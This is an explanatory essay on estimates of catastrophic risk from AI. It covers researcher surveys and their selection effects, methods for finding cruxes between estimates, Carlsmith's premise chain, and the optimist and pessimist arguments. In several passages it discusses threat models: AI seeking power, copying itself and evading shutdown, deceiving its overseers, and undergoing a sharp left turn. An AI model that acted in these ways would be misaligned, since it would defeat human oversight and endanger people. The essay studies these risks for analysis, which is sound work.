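AE Studio, a company that does its own alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in 2024. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* that respondents generally didn't think alignment research was on track to solve alignment, or that existing projects covered the plausible approaches well. About two-thirds supported pausing or slowing AI development. The main results do not include a survival estimate.

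A researcher can doubt that research is on track without expecting a catastrophe, because they might expect a pause to buy time or the problem to turn out easier than it looks. AE Studio wants people to try neglected approaches and reads the result as support for that, so its interpretation deserves a little more caution than its data.

Berg and colleagues asked respondents what they thought and what they believed the community thought. Most did not expect AGI within five years but wrongly predicted that most of their colleagues did. They also expected colleagues to see safety work and work on AI capabilities as incompatible, but the community clearly leaned towards seeing them as compatible. They were much better at predicting which research directions others found promising. The errors matter for anyone who adjusts their estimate towards "what the field thinks", because even researchers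 in the field can be wrong about that.

Most respondents were under 30, and only about 40% had been involved in the field for two years or more. Nearly all respondents found the survey through a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people have discussed AI risk since the 2000s. The summit survey reached mainly leaders, so differences between the two surveys' results could easily come from seniority.

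### The informal record

Before these surveys existed, people quoted whatever polls and remarks they could find, and many still do. The oldest poll comes from a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports that participants' median estimate of the chance of human extinction before 2100 was 5% from superintelligent AI, the same as from nanotechnology weapons, and 19% from all causes.

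The participants' median estimate for AI killing at least a billion people was 5%, the same as for AI causing human extinction. For war, the medians were 30% for a billion deaths and 4% for extinction. The participants seem to have thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably go on to kill everyone, which is very different from how people usually think about wars.

Sandberg and Bostrom advised interpreting the results cautiously. They had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the medians could be too high. Their report doesn't give the number of respondents. They also didn't ask how likely superintelligent AI was to exist by 2100, so nobody can work out how dangerous the participants thought it would be if it did.

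In *Elites and AI* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, quotes about ten people on whether the world's elites would handle the arrival of AI well, and warns that they represent no particular group. The only survival figure comes from Anna Salamon, a MIRI researcher, who said many of her colleagues would call a 40% chance of human survival "absurdly optimistic". She disagreed, partly because she expected AI to be a long way off and partly because nobody profits from an AI that kills everyone. Muehlhauser also removed a quotation from Yudkowsky after noticing that other readers understood it differently, which shows that inferring an estimate from a remark is unreliable.

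FHI staff recorded their own estimates on a whiteboard near their meeting area. The Future of Life Institute's profile of the centre, *FHI*, describes a graph of estimates of the chance that humanity dies out within 100 years, with the highest at 40%. People debating AI have since cited a photograph of a 2014 FHI staff poll, apparently of the same kind. Bensinger concluded from it that most of the staff would probably have put extinction from AI below 10%. He added that this conclusion might not hold for other existential catastrophes, or if staff thought AGI was dangerous but more than a century away.

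The most quoted of these remarks is in Muehlhauser (2015), *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, a response to two popular posts by the blogger Tim Urban. Muehlhauser said that the people Urban was describing were often more pessimistic than Urban suggested, and that many of them were roughly "65%-85% confident" that superintelligence would lead to human extinction. He didn't say how many people he meant or how he knew. Since he led MIRI, he may have been thinking mostly of people close to it, in which case his remark agrees well with the MIRI answers of 2021.

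A more reassuring range also circulated as expert opinion. The careers charity 80,000 Hours interviewed several AI risk researchers and put the chance of a serious catastrophe from machine intelligence within a century at between 1% and 10%. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a participant in an online discussion cited this range as the apparent consensus of the most prominent researchers. Bensinger replied that it mainly represented the view of the 80,000 Hours team. Neither this range nor the more pessimistic one came from a count of experts.

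In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026) used online polls to invite readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to agree or disagree with statements about alignment. One statement was that worlds with many competing powers will "compete away" more than 90% of the value that would otherwise survive. They didn't ask for a survival estimate, and anyone could vote.

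The comments show that such votes only loosely reflect beliefs. One voter agreed that partly aligned AI would probably keep its values stable, apparently because he thought the world was more likely than not to survive, but the organisers had only meant to ask whether such an AI would later change its own values. In a later round, which added a panel of 15 researchers, a reader declined to take part because his answers could range from strong agreement to strong disagreement depending on the definitions.

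| Date | Who answered | Question | Number | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | Participants in an Oxford conference on catastrophic risks | Extinction through superintelligent AI before 2100 | not published | 5% |
| 2013 | People quoted in a collection of opinions | Whether elites will handle AI well | about 10 | none |
| About 2014 | FHI staff | Extinction within 100 years from any cause | unknown | unknown (highest 40%) |
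| 2015 | Thinkers that Tim Urban wrote about | Extinction through superintelligence | no count | none ("65%-85%" for many) |
| August 2020 | Staff of safety and governance organisations, and independent researchers | Existential catastrophe due to AI at any time | 75 | 10% |
| May 2021 | Staff of six organisations, and former OpenAI staff | Future worth drastically less for lack of technical safety research | 44 | 20% |
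| May 2021 | The same people | Future worth drastically less because AI doesn't do what its deployers wanted | 44 | 30% |
| 2024 | Alignment researchers, mostly from LessWrong | State of the field | about 125 | no risk estimate among main results |
| February 2026 | Attendees of the Summit on Existential Security | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 from any cause | 59 | 25% |
| June 2026 | Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum | Agreement with statements about alignment | open to all | no risk estimate |

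### How the samples differ from the people one wants to ask about

Surveys of AI safety researchers are subject to selection effects, which are distortions that arise when something related to the question affects whose answers are included. The biggest comes from career choice. People who think the danger is tiny mostly find other work, so surveys of the field leave them out, which raises the average risk estimate. Career choice probably also shortens the average timeline estimate, because someone who expects AGI in a hundred years has less reason to work on its safety now. People worried mainly about the harm AI does today are likely to call themselves AI ethicists and not appear in these samples.

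Temperament may add to this. AE Studio's respondents scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, which involves sensitivity to negative emotion, and Berg and colleagues suggest this may be part of what draws people to the work. But they also scored higher on openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, and the survey can't show whether any of these traits changed their risk estimates.

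Career choice also filters out the most pessimistic people. People are more likely to take up safety research if they think it can help, and those who think so are likely to expect a better outcome. The 2020 respondents, who thought their community's work mattered a good deal, fit this description. Someone certain that nothing can prevent catastrophe has little reason to apply. Hopelessness probably keeps fewer people out of the field than lack of worry does.

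Part of the gap between safety researchers and others may reflect what safety researchers learned, since some of them may have started out relaxed and become worried by studying the subject. Similarly, the machine learning researchers who had thought more about AI risk may have given higher estimates because thinking about it worried them, or they may have thought about it more because they were already worried. Separating these explanations would require surveying people before they entered the field and again several years later, which none of these surveys did.

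An organiser's choice of invitees can raise or lower the average estimate. The change in MIRI's share between 2020 and 2021 could alone move a mean by about eight percentage points. Inviting more people from MIRI to the summit would probably have raised its median, while inviting more academic machine learning researchers would probably have lowered it. An organiser who invited the best-known critics of the prevailing view would also get a wider spread than one who invited colleagues and their friends, whether the average rose or fell.

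It is harder to tell whether non-response raised or lowered the estimates. Bensinger warned that people's views may have made them more or less likely to answer. He checked whether MIRI staff had replied unusually often. They made up 15% of the people he wrote to and 19% of respondents who named an employer, a small difference for a sample this size. People with high estimates left more comments than others, so they may have been keener to take part, which would push the figures up. But 62% of recipients never answered, and their views are unknown. The summit survey is further limited to people who consented to publication.

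Concern for reputation can affect the estimates people give in public. In a comment under *Existential risk from AI survey results* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a respondent to the 2020 survey remembered feeling uneasy about answering 65% when he expected many reputable peers to say 10%. He worried about making himself or the community look weird. He gave his real numbers, in a survey he believed was anonymous, but others in his position might round down or keep quiet when their names are attached, which would make public estimates too low.

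Anonymous surveys don't produce consistently higher figures than public statements, as they should if pressure to give low estimates were the main influence. The 2008 and 2020 polls were anonymous and produced medians of 5% and 10%, while some of the highest figures on record come from people who speak openly, such as Yudkowsky. Alarming estimates are also repeated more widely than mild ones, as the spread of the 65%-85% remark suggests. This raises the named estimates that other people hear, even though the pressure lowers the ones people give.

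### Why the surveys cannot be averaged

The surveys in the table can't show whether safety researchers have become more worried, because none of them asked the same people the same question twice. The medians went from 5% in 2008 to 25% in 2026, but the question, the group and the answer format changed every time. The biggest jump, from 10% to 30%, took place within nine months in surveys of overlapping groups, and much of it came from how the surveys were run.

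Averaging is no better, because the result doesn't estimate the probability of any single event. The mean of the four medians from 2008, 2020, 2021 (using the research question) and 2026 is 15%. That figure combines answers about extinction through superintelligence by 2100, existential catastrophe from AI at any time, the effects of a shortage of one kind of research, and human disempowerment from any cause. Converting these answers to a common question would require each respondent's views on timelines, other dangers and what makes a future valuable, which the surveys mostly didn't collect.

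The answers aren't independent either. MIRI, FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy staff received both the 2020 and the 2021 survey, so pooling the results counts some people twice. Michael Aird, who compiled a public database of existential risk estimates, cautions in his notes that many of the estimators had probably seen each other's figures and talked at length. If one essay persuades fifty researchers to say 20%, their fifty answers contain little more evidence than the essay did. Surveying more people from the same circle makes the average more stable but no more likely to be right.

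Comparisons within a single survey avoid several of these problems, because everyone answered the same question at the same time. Examples are the difference between MIRI and the other organisations in 2021, and the effect that the 2020 respondents expected from their own community's work. These comparisons still depend on who replied, but they don't require comparing conference guests from 2008 with summit attendees from 2026.

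## How to find where two estimates part

Two people who give different survival estimates may be answering different questions. Before arguing, they should agree on the outcome, the deadline and how much safety work to assume. If a gap remains, they can split the estimate into steps that must all happen for the catastrophe to occur. Each person gives a probability for every step, assuming the earlier steps have happened, and they compare answers one step at a time. They can then look for a crux in the steps where they differ most. A crux is a question whose answer would change at least one person's conclusion.

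### A worked example

Suppose Maya and Tom both want to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century, and they use three steps.

| Step | Maya | Tom | Maya's figure divided by Tom's | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers build advanced AI | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 5% |
| It is misaligned despite research | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 42% |
| Nobody catches and corrects the failure | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 53% |
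| All three (the risk) | 43% | 3.2% | 13.5 | 100% |

Maya's risk is 13.5 times Tom's, which is the product of the three ratios above it. Logarithms turn that product into a sum, so each step gets a share of the gap:

ln 1.125 + ln 3 + ln 4 = 0.118 + 1.099 + 1.386 = 2.603 = ln 13.5.

Dividing each term by 2.603 gives the percentages in the last column. The gap can't be divided this way in percentage points, because each change adds more to Tom's risk once he has made the others. If he adopted only Maya's figure for correction, his risk would rise by 9.6 points. Adopting only her figure for misalignment would add 6.4 points, and adopting only her figure for whether AI gets built would add 0.4. Those increases total 16.4 points, but the gap is 40.

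So Maya and Tom should ask why they disagree about correction, rather than waste time arguing about whether anyone will build advanced AI. Perhaps Tom thinks that companies fix the cause of a dangerous failure when they find one, while Maya thinks they only patch the symptom. If good evidence for Tom's view would move Maya's figure for correction from 0.8 to 0.4, lowering her total to 22%, they have found a crux. A step can account for half the gap without containing a crux if neither person can name anything that would change their figure.

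The calculation compares risks, so it can hide a large disagreement between two pessimists. If one puts the risk at 90% and the other at 99%, they barely differ by this measure, although the first thinks survival is ten times as likely as the second does. They would do better to split the chance of survival instead of the risk.

### Carlsmith's estimate and the trouble with long chains

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the best-known estimate of this kind, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith assigned a probability to each premise of an argument that power-seeking AI systems will cause a catastrophe by 2070.

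| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its situation | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Versions that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive versions that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
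| This grows until humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Other people divide the argument differently. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023), for example, separates the claim that AI systems will develop misaligned goals from the claim that they will seek power to achieve them. The subject doesn't determine how many steps the argument should have, which is a problem if the number affects the estimate.

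Yudkowsky thinks that splitting an outcome into many steps and multiplying their probabilities makes the total too low, and he calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. A favourite example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and arrived at 2%. Trump cleared all six. One surprise can't prove that 2% was wrong, but people hesitate to give any step 95% or more, so every step they add pulls the total down. Ten steps at 80% each, for example, give a total of 11%.

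When estimating the chance of each step, people also forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless about AI. Misalignment and failure to correct it each have a 10% chance in a careful world and a 70% chance in a careless one. Averaged over the two worlds, each step has a 40% chance, and multiplying gives a 16% chance of both. The right answer is 25%, because misalignment is evidence that the world is careless, which makes failure to correct it more likely.

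A chain also covers only one route to disaster. Carlsmith says AI could cause an existential catastrophe in other ways, so his total is not a complete p(doom).

Splitting a question into steps can also favour pessimists. A pessimist can list ten things that must go right for humanity to survive, give each of them 80%, and conclude that survival has an 11% chance. The method biases estimates against whichever outcome requires every step to happen. One check is to estimate both survival and catastrophe this way. The two should add up to 100%, so a person who gets 11% for survival and 5% for catastrophe has made a mistake somewhere.

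Splitting an estimate into steps exposes its weakest assumptions. Maya might say 43% for years without noticing that she had assumed correction almost never works. Once she writes down 0.8 for that step, Tom can ask her about it. She shouldn't treat the product of the steps as more trustworthy than her overall judgement, but if the two disagree, she needs to revise one of them. Three to six steps are usually enough.

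### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find cruxes between real people in April and May 2023, after its tournament had failed to bring superforecasters and AI experts into agreement. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would settle their dispute. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes two groups of eleven participants. One group was sceptical and included nine superforecasters. The other was concerned about AI, and the organisers found its members partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

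Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Participants debated in writing and met in pairs every two weeks for calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined narrowly as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A takeover that left many people alive and reasonably prosperous wouldn't count.

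The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because of how policymakers and the public were responding to AI.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could state most of the other's best arguments. A commenter on Rosenberg and colleagues' *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Forecasting Research Institute) noticed that the sceptics' summaries left out the argument that survival requires many things to go right. But the report quotes only one concerned participant making that argument, so the sceptics may not have heard it much.

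This kind of stubbornness occurs in other fields too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether anyone's beliefs had changed. About 34% said they had, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated.

### What the cruxes explained

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and forecasters gave estimates for the most promising. Nearly all of these would have an answer by 2030. A good crux had to be reasonably likely to happen and able to change someone's estimate by a lot. The table gives the median probability of catastrophe by 2100 that each group would estimate after learning the answer. Medians in the same row can come from different people.

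| Event by 2030 | Concerned, if yes | Concerned, if no | Sceptics, if yes | Sceptics, if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 23% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group agree that a solution to alignment should work in principle | 2% | 24% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 6% | 32% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
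| The median superforecaster gives at least 5% to extinction by AI | 28% | 17% | 1% | 0.02% |
| The US economy grows by 4% a year or more | 25% | 25% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The question about copying and evading shutdown, which named the evaluation organisation METR (then called ARC Evals), reduced disagreement most. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%. If evaluators found these abilities, the concerned participant would rise to 30.5% and the sceptic would hardly move, so the gap would widen. If evaluators didn't find them, the concerned participant would drop to 19.4%. Weighted by how likely the pair thought each result was, the gap would shrink by about 5%, or roughly one percentage point, mostly because the concerned participant would become less worried.

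News about whether alignment researchers had become less worried would, on average, push the groups further apart, because the concerned group would respond to it and most sceptics would ignore it. Of the questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. That is reasonable to care about, but the other side learns nothing about AI from it. Two people who reach this point should discuss what would change those experts' minds.

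Economic growth is an example of a popular topic that failed as a crux, because participants disagreed about what it would mean for the risk of catastrophe. The concerned group's median forecast was a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, compared with 2% for the sceptics. Ten participants thought such growth would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four thought it would make no difference. Some took explosive growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, others as a sign that people had managed to control AI.

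The effects are small partly because of arithmetic. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it above 1%, because that possibility alone would put the current estimate above 0.1%. The organisers also didn't ask what people would believe after several surprises at once, and a combination of events might explain much more than any one of them.

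### What remained

Both groups expected powerful AI, meaning AI that could outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance by 2100 and the median concerned participant 88%. Sceptics gave a 20% chance that people would build such AI but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group. If we treat these medians as steps, as in Maya and Tom's table, arrival and deployment together explain less than 5% of the final gap. By this rough calculation, nearly all the disagreement is about what happens after deployment.

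Most of the disagreement concerned what AI systems would try to do. The concerned group's median for AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100 was 12%, about 600 times the sceptics' 0.02%. For people using AI to cause extinction, the medians were much closer, at 0.5% and 0.03%. Sceptics also argued that killing everyone is very hard. That can't be the whole explanation, because the concerned group still gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, while the sceptics gave 1%.

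They also disagreed about speed. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics expected slow progress in robotics, slow adoption and many less common tasks to keep needing people. The groups' estimates for the next thousand years were fairly similar. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a set of very bad outcomes from AI that included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. Several sceptics considered their own figures worryingly high. So for many sceptics, a low risk by 2100 meant that humanity had more time, and a sceptic who came to expect a much faster transition might lose much of that reassurance.

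### Why some researchers expect safety

Optimists who work on AI tend to hope that people will correct problems as they appear. Around 2019 AI Impacts interviewed five relatively optimistic researchers (Christiano, Shah, the safety researcher Adam Gleave, the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Ernest Davis) and reported that all of them seemed to expect AI to improve without a sudden jump. If progress is gradual, weaker systems would fail first, in ways people could survive and learn from.

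Rohin Shah, who summarised four of the interviews, expected people to use that time because nobody wants to build misaligned AI. He worried less than most about companies racing. He argued that a company that goes slightly faster gains slightly more influence over the future but slightly raises the chance that everyone dies, which is a bad trade even for a selfish company. He admitted that this argument fails if people disagree about whether the danger is real, or if a small lead could bring decisive power. He gave a 70% chance of doom if AI improved in a sudden jump, though with much less confidence than in his other figures.

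Christiano thought the arguments for catastrophe were plausible but could fail in many places. He called these "saving throws", after the dice rolls that let characters escape harm in role-playing games. Catastrophe would be avoided if the problem didn't exist, if modest effort solved it, or if people agreed not to build the dangerous systems. If three saving throws each had an independent 50% chance of working, the risk would be only 12.5%. But this estimate also relies on multiplying several probabilities, and if one saving throw fails, the others are probably more likely to fail too, which would put the risk above 12.5%.

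He also argued that researchers usually either solve a clean algorithmic problem within ten years or prove it impossible, so the lack of a solution to alignment was weak evidence about its difficulty. Shah replied that alignment isn't a clean problem, because nobody can state it without vague notions such as "trying to do something". Gleave thought there was only about a 10% chance that the problem was as hard as it is in a caricature of MIRI's view, where any design without a mathematical foundation is unsafe. He expected better AI techniques to help with safety too.

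Hanson's case rested more on history. He expected AI to take centuries because progress in most fields comes from many small improvements. That part of his case has weakened most as researchers' timelines have shortened. Another of his arguments doesn't depend on when AI arrives. Economists study principals, such as shareholders, who rely on agents who know more than they do, and Hanson said the resulting losses tend to be limited. Shah thought this couldn't hold for perfectly rational agents, and had found few papers on the point.

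Bergal noticed that many of the reasons weren't technical. For example, economists and sociologists have as much to say as safety researchers about whether companies will stop and repair a broken system or hack around the fault. This question is also unusually easy to study, since technology companies have had decades of chances to fix faults at the expense of short-term profit.

More recent optimists make a similar case but put more emphasis on institutions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisations adopt new technology slowly, so AI's effects will arrive over decades even if its abilities improve fast. They also want safety to rest on monitoring, limited access and other defences outside the model, so that one misaligned system doesn't cause a disaster.

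### Why others expect failure

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that this kind of trial and error will stop working when it matters most. Developers train a huge network until it behaves well rather than writing its aims into it, so the aims it ends up with may differ from what they rewarded. Evolution, for example, shaped humans to seek energy-rich food, and humans went on to invent sweeteners with no calories. A superintelligence with slightly wrong aims would have uses for the resources people need to live, and people would be unable to stop it. Researchers can learn a lot from earlier failures, but not from the first failure of a system strong enough to win, because nobody would survive it.

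In terms of the three-step example, Yudkowsky and Soares think both misalignment and failure to correct it are almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. They therefore disagree with Shah on a specific point. He thinks that lessons from weak systems will carry over to strong ones, or that AI somewhat smarter than humans can help oversee the next generation. They think the strong system will differ in the ways that matter. In 2019, Christiano gave a similar account of MIRI's position, which was that the problem is so hard that trial and error will produce only solutions that appear to work.

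The evolution analogy is weaker than the rest of the argument because AI developers can inspect their results and change their methods halfway through, while evolution had no such oversight. But the analogy shows that an optimiser can produce a mind that wants something other than what it was selected for. The open question is how often that happens when people are watching and intervening.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, reaches a less extreme conclusion in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He accepts that current language models are mostly well aligned, as optimists often point out, but he thinks the hard parts of alignment haven't come up yet. People can still check most of what today's models do, but they will have to supervise future systems whose work they can't fully understand. Good behaviour in familiar situations also doesn't show that a system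 will behave well in new ones. He worries especially about training AI to pursue goals over long periods, because seeking power is useful for so many long-term goals that training could reward it by accident.

Two people whose estimates differ can use Hubinger's essay to discuss what a well-behaved model today implies about a much more capable one, and which experiments would show how the two differ. These questions are more useful than whether today's chatbots are nice. An optimist who expects good behaviour to generalise should be willing to say what failure would look like.

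### Where each person starts

Two people can agree on all the evidence and still reach very different estimates because they started with different priors, the probabilities they held before looking at it. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, has the impression that some people start near a 50% chance that AI will kill everyone. They ask how the world would look different if it weren't going to, as if they needed evidence to lower their estimate. Others, including Garfinkel, start with a low estimate and feel that someone has to give them an argument for raising it.

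Under Bayes' rule, a person's odds of catastrophe after seeing the evidence are their earlier odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence. That strength is how many times more likely the evidence would be if catastrophe were coming than if it weren't.

| Strength of the evidence | Starting at 50% | Starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 83% | 5% |
| 100 times | 99% | 50% |

Strong evidence would eventually bring the two estimates together, but Garfinkel points out that there is little of it for AI risk. Climate researchers can use tested models and past temperature records, while researchers studying misaligned AI rely on analogies, abstract arguments and systems that may be quite unlike future ones. Estimates therefore stay close to where they started. Garfinkel guesses that greater clarity about any risk of this kind would probably make people less worried. He still thinks it can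 be rational to worry most about the risk nobody can analyse well, because nobody can rule it out either.

Christiano's argument for starting with a low prior was that few things can each destroy 10% of the future's expected value, because otherwise none would be left. A reader of Shah's summary objected that several dangers can each remove a large share of whatever the others leave. Ten independent dangers that each removed 10% would still leave about 35%. So the argument supports a low prior only for someone who already thinks the future is likely to go fairly well.

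Sceptics in the adversarial collaboration started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both comparisons are relevant, but neither is close enough to advanced AI to settle the disagreement. Still, one concerned participant lowered their estimate after learning more about how often other species died out once humans appeared.

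The groups also disagreed about how much a theoretical argument should change anyone's initial estimate. Concerned participants gave more weight to arguments with several steps. A commenter on the institute's summary suggested that this might just follow from their position, because a sceptic can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, while anyone predicting a break with the past has to explain it. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, no matter who has to make them. The reply is a good reason to start with a low estimate, but it doesn't help anyone choose between 1% and 0.001%.

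Sometimes the starting points differ because people are answering different questions. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a six-sided die with one face known to have a star and three that might. Someone who counts only the known star would put the chance of rolling a star at 1/6, while someone asked whether a star could come up might say 4/6. Similarly, one person may base their p(doom) only on dangers they consider demonstrated, while another may include every danger that nobody has ruled out.

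To test for a difference in priors, each person can say how likely they would have thought catastrophe was before hearing any argument about AI, what they are comparing AI with, and how much each argument changed their estimate. Suppose Tom started at a 1% chance of catastrophe, Maya started at 50%, and both think the evidence multiplies the odds of catastrophe by five. Debating that evidence further won't bring their estimates together, because they already agree on how strong it is. They should discuss whether AI is more like earlier technologies or the arrival of a new species.

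## Do optimists miss strategic considerations?

Maya may also think her estimate differs from Tom's because he hasn't thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong. Some pessimists similarly suspect that optimists in general miss strategic considerations. A strategic consideration is a fact or argument about how people will build, use or govern AI that would change a survival estimate or a choice of what to work on. For example, a company afraid of losing a race may cut its safety testing short. The optimists' argument that weaker systems will fail first is also a strategic consideration, but it supports optimism.

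The claim that optimists miss strategic considerations has two parts. The first is that people with higher survival estimates tend to know fewer of the relevant considerations, and the second is that they would lower their estimates if they learned the rest. Either part could be true without the other. Optimists might know less than pessimists but find most of what they had missed reassuring. Or everyone, including pessimists, might be missing the same reasons for pessimism, in which case all the estimates are too high but differences in knowledge don't explain why they differ.

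### Who comes close to making the claim

Wei Dai, who writes about AI risk on LessWrong, calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), he argues that these decision-makers are unlikely to allow an AI to be deployed while a legible problem remains unsolved. They may well allow deployment despite an illegible problem, which is obscure or hard to understand. Dai infers that researchers who solve legible problems bring deployment forward and leave less time for the illegible ones. If he is right, an optimist who raises her survival estimate whenever researchers solve a legible problem may be making a mistake, because the solution could lower the chance of survival.

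Dai thinks others still value work on legible problems "perhaps because they disagree with or are unaware of this line of reasoning". Someone unaware of the argument might change her estimate on hearing it, but someone who disagrees has already rejected it. One reason to reject it, given by a commenter, is that leaders don't seem to stop for visible problems. The Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders deploy AI regardless, solving a legible problem doesn't bring deployment any closer, and Dai's argument is much weaker. A person could accept this reply and still end up more pessimistic than Dai, because leaders' willingness to ignore obvious dangers is also a reason for pessimism.

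Some years earlier, when Rohin Shah, himself an optimist, summarised the interviews with optimistic researchers, Dai suggested that some kinds of risk might not have occurred to him. Shah answered that he was optimistic about all the problems people had proposed, including the philosophical ones that concern Dai most, so he already knew of the risks Dai thought he might have missed. But he added that over the previous week he had become less optimistic about competition between AI developers, mostly from talking to people who study AI governance.

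Nate Soares has made a similar complaint about researchers' plans. He expects a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour does not. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), he goes through a series of plans in imaginary dialogues with the people behind them, and warns that he has probably misrepresented some of them. One plan is to train AI to be truthful and then ask it whether it is plotting anything. Soares asks what would keep it truthful after the turn.

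Another plan relies on each step of training making the AI more capable while also teaching it what its developers want. Soares replies that many of the AI's abilities will come from elsewhere, just as people get many of theirs from culture and textbooks rather than genes. He describes the plan as "simply assuming this hard problem away", but accepts that its supporters may not believe the problem is real and says he would like to hear why. In another dialogue, an imaginary researcher with views like Shah's has heard about the sharp left turn and thinks Soares is overconfident about it. So Soares's complaint is partly about people who know about the consideration but give it little weight.

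### A small model

Whether learning more makes people gloomier depends on what there is to learn. Suppose everyone starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of survival, or 80%. There are ten considerations, of which six are bad and multiply the odds of survival by 0.6, and four are good and multiply them by 1.5. A person who knows all ten has odds of

4 × 0.6⁶ × 1.5⁴ = 0.94,

which is a survival estimate of 49%. A person who knows three of the bad ones and two of the good ones has odds of 1.94, or 66%. In this world the less informed person is the optimist, as the claim would have it. But if six of the ten are good and four are bad, the result reverses.

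| What the person knows | Six bad, four good | Four bad, six good |
|---|---|---|
| None of the considerations | 80% | 80% |
| Half of each kind | 66% | 83% |
| All ten | 49% | 86% |

In the last column, the person who knows half of each kind is more pessimistic than the one who knows everything. So proving that optimists know less wouldn't show that they are too optimistic. We would also need to know that what they are missing is mostly bad, and optimists and pessimists disagree about that.

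The model assumes that the considerations are independent, but real ones often aren't. For example, "the AI might deceive its overseers" and "safety tests might miss a dangerous AI" partly restate the same worry. If two of the six bad considerations just restate two of the other bad ones, the correct estimate is 72%, but a person who counts all ten separately still gets 49%. Knowing more arguments makes this mistake easier to make, because the same worry can appear in many essays under different names.

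One consideration can also change how much others matter. A commenter asked Dai which of his philosophical problems couldn't wait until people had built a corrigible AGI, meaning one that lets them correct it. If most could wait, that one fact would cancel much of a long list of dangers. The commenter also warned that somebody would have to decide when and how to correct the AI, and that the public might insist on changing right answers into wrong ones.

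### Bad news that nobody has told you yet

A few days later, Dai's *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025) listed the considerations he had tried to bring to people's attention over the years. He worries that human moral views may be largely a product of competition for status, and that people who gain power from AI may be corrupted by it or turn out to have had alarming values all along. He also thinks that attack will probably be easier than defence, and that advanced AI could concentrate power by making very large organisations more efficient. Dai felt somewhat hopeless about explaining all this to the people who matter. He thought it might work better to convince decision-makers that there are probably important problems they can't see, so that they don't make big decisions based only on the visible ones.

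Anyone who expects that learning about more strategic problems would, on average, lower their survival estimate should lower it now. Under probability theory, a person's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they might hold after learning more, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Suppose Tom puts survival at 80%, but thinks that after a month of reading there is a 70% chance he will say 70% and a 30% chance he will say 90%. The average is 76%, so he should say 76% before he starts reading.

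After making that change, he should no longer expect reading to lower his estimate on average. An optimist who disagrees with Dai about what she is missing may be wrong without being inconsistent. The rule applies to pessimists too. If Maya expects to worry less once she knows more about how companies test their models, she should already worry a little less.

The rule does allow a person to expect mostly bad surprises. Tom could think there is a 90% chance that the next consideration he hears will lower his estimate from 80% to 78%, and a 10% chance that it will raise it to 98%. The weighted average is still 80%. A person who keeps hearing new reasons for worry therefore hasn't necessarily been too optimistic. That also depends on how much each reason moved them, and whether one good surprise could make up for several small bad ones.

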